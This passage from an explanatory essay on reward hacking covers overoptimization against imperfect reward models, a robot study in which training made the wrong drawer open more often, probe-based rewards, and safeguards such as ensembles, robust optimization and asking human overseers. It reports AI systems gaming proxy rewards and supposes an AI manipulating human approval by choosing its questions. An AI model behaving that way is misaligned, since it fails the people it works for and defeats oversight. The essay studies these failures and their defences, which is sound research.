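Researchers have tested parts of the argument by training AI systems against imperfect reward models. The classic work is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against one reward model eventually lowered the score from a better one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This happened both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-*n* selection, where a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a curve for best-of-*n* selection that amounts to

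true quality = *a*√*K* − *bK*, plus a constant

*K* grows with the logarithm of *n*, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and the constant is 0, more optimization first raises quality, from 3 when *K* is 1 to a peak of 4 when *K* is 4, and then lowers it, back to 0 when *K* is 16. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round helps less than the one before.

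A later paper, *Chasing the Tail* (2025), derives a formula in which a reward model's mistakes about high-scoring answers matter far more than its mistakes about low-scoring ones. A reward model that misjudges high-scoring answers can look acceptable under weak optimization but fail under strong optimization, like the concept in the example of the 1,000 plans. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real failure of this sort. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model trained on its scores kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

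The most detailed recent test involves robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using reward models that score its performance from camera images. They compared the results with training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was completed. The table shows changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
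| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer, a reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Two common checks missed the problem. The robot succeeded more often after training, and Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, with an AUC of 0.85. But most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved little. The AUC was only 0.54 for distinguishing successes from openings of the wrong drawer. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, training on Robometer nearly tripled the rate of opening the wrong drawer, from 8.3% to 24.2%.

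They explain this with a standard result about training that penalizes drifting away from the original policy:

new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / β)

Here *r* is the outcome's score, and a smaller β means stronger optimization. As optimization begins, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even if some of them score higher. Opening the wrong drawer scored no higher than success but well above an attempt that achieved nothing, so training replaced many of those attempts with successes and many others with openings of the wrong drawer.

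The argument's second premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be for moderate optimization. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the average score is 5 and a bad plan wrongly scores 8. A perfect maximizer would choose a plan that scores 10 instead, but a partly optimized agent would choose the bad plan more often than it did before optimization. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which training slows because the model gets stuck near a bad output with a middling score.

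Luo and colleagues also used their rule before training to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often in a task where it had to stack a particular one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

These experiments support the claim that optimization makes some errors more common, but offer less support for the claim that it finds strange new ones. The simulated robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before this training, so the error was neither rare nor strange.

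An experiment on an internal concept had a more encouraging result. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge from a Gemma model's activations whether it had properly retracted or corrected a false claim, then used the probes' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The resulting system, which used a monitor to point out suspect claims and chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The improvement was slightly smaller when the system didn't choose among 32 attempts.

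This is the closest published test of making an AI pursue one of its own concepts, and the concept held up under a fair amount of optimization. But several features of the design helped. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by changing how it represented its claims. The researchers had also trained the probes on the same kind of corrections, with labels from a grader that could search the web, whereas nobody can look up whether pausing a simulated mind for a century harms it. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from the corrections and from the effect of inserting them into the text as the model wrote.

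### Safeguards and what they assume

One safeguard is to detect unfamiliar cases and keep the agent from acting on its scores for them. This assumes that the detector will flag the cases a concept gets wrong as unfamiliar. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* offers a little support for this assumption, since the activations for eight answers that exploited the reward model differed clearly from those for eight normal answers. But the robot opening the wrong drawer was a familiar kind of behavior, so such a detector would probably have missed it.

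Luo and colleagues propose checking a reward model before training by testing whether it scores a given kind of failure higher than the outcomes that failure could replace. The check's prediction was right in all nine studies where they tried it. They also repaired Robometer by rescoring each attempt on images edited to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. Training on this reward increased successes by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. Someone has to know what kind of error to look for to use the check, and which details are irrelevant to make the repair. The check also works only for errors the system already makes, which excludes most unprecedented cases.

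An agent can also act cautiously when it is uncertain which version of a concept is right. Suppose it has two versions of its value concept, each of which wrongly gives a score of 50 to ten of the 1,000 plans, and it rates every plan by the lower of the two scores. If the errors are independent, the maximizer's error rate falls from 100% to about 10%, which is the chance that both versions overrate the same plan. If both versions learned from the same human cases and share the same ten errors, the rate stays at 100%. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from combining several reward models as partial.

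*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and optimizes for the worst case among all the true rewards that might lie behind an imperfect one. If this set is too broad, the agent becomes too cautious to be useful. For example, an AI that treated every file as a possible moral patient could never delete one. The paper narrows the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This protects against wrong weights, but not against a missing feature, such as whether a mind has a backup.

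Asking people assumes that they can understand the case in time and that the AI won't choose the question to get a particular answer. Hibbard later amended his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce whatever it counted as a person agreeing. That objection applies to an AI whose goal is to hear "yes", but it has less force if asking is a fixed step in the AI's procedure and the AI gains nothing from either answer. Developers could also have someone other than the AI write the question, or require several descriptions of the same plan and reject the plan if the overseer refuses any of them. In the example with 20 descriptions, requiring the overseer to hear five would always block the deletion, since only two lead to approval.

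Developers can also limit optimization directly, by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its original behavior, stopping training early, or having an agent choose at random among acceptable plans. *PIRA* notes that such methods often keep a model from performing as well as it could. They also don't eliminate errors. An agent that filters its plans and then chooses at random picks a wrongly scored plan only 2% of the time, but over 100 independent decisions it has an 86% chance of picking at least one. That risk may be acceptable if people can notice and reverse the mistake, but not if the plan deletes a mind that has no backup.
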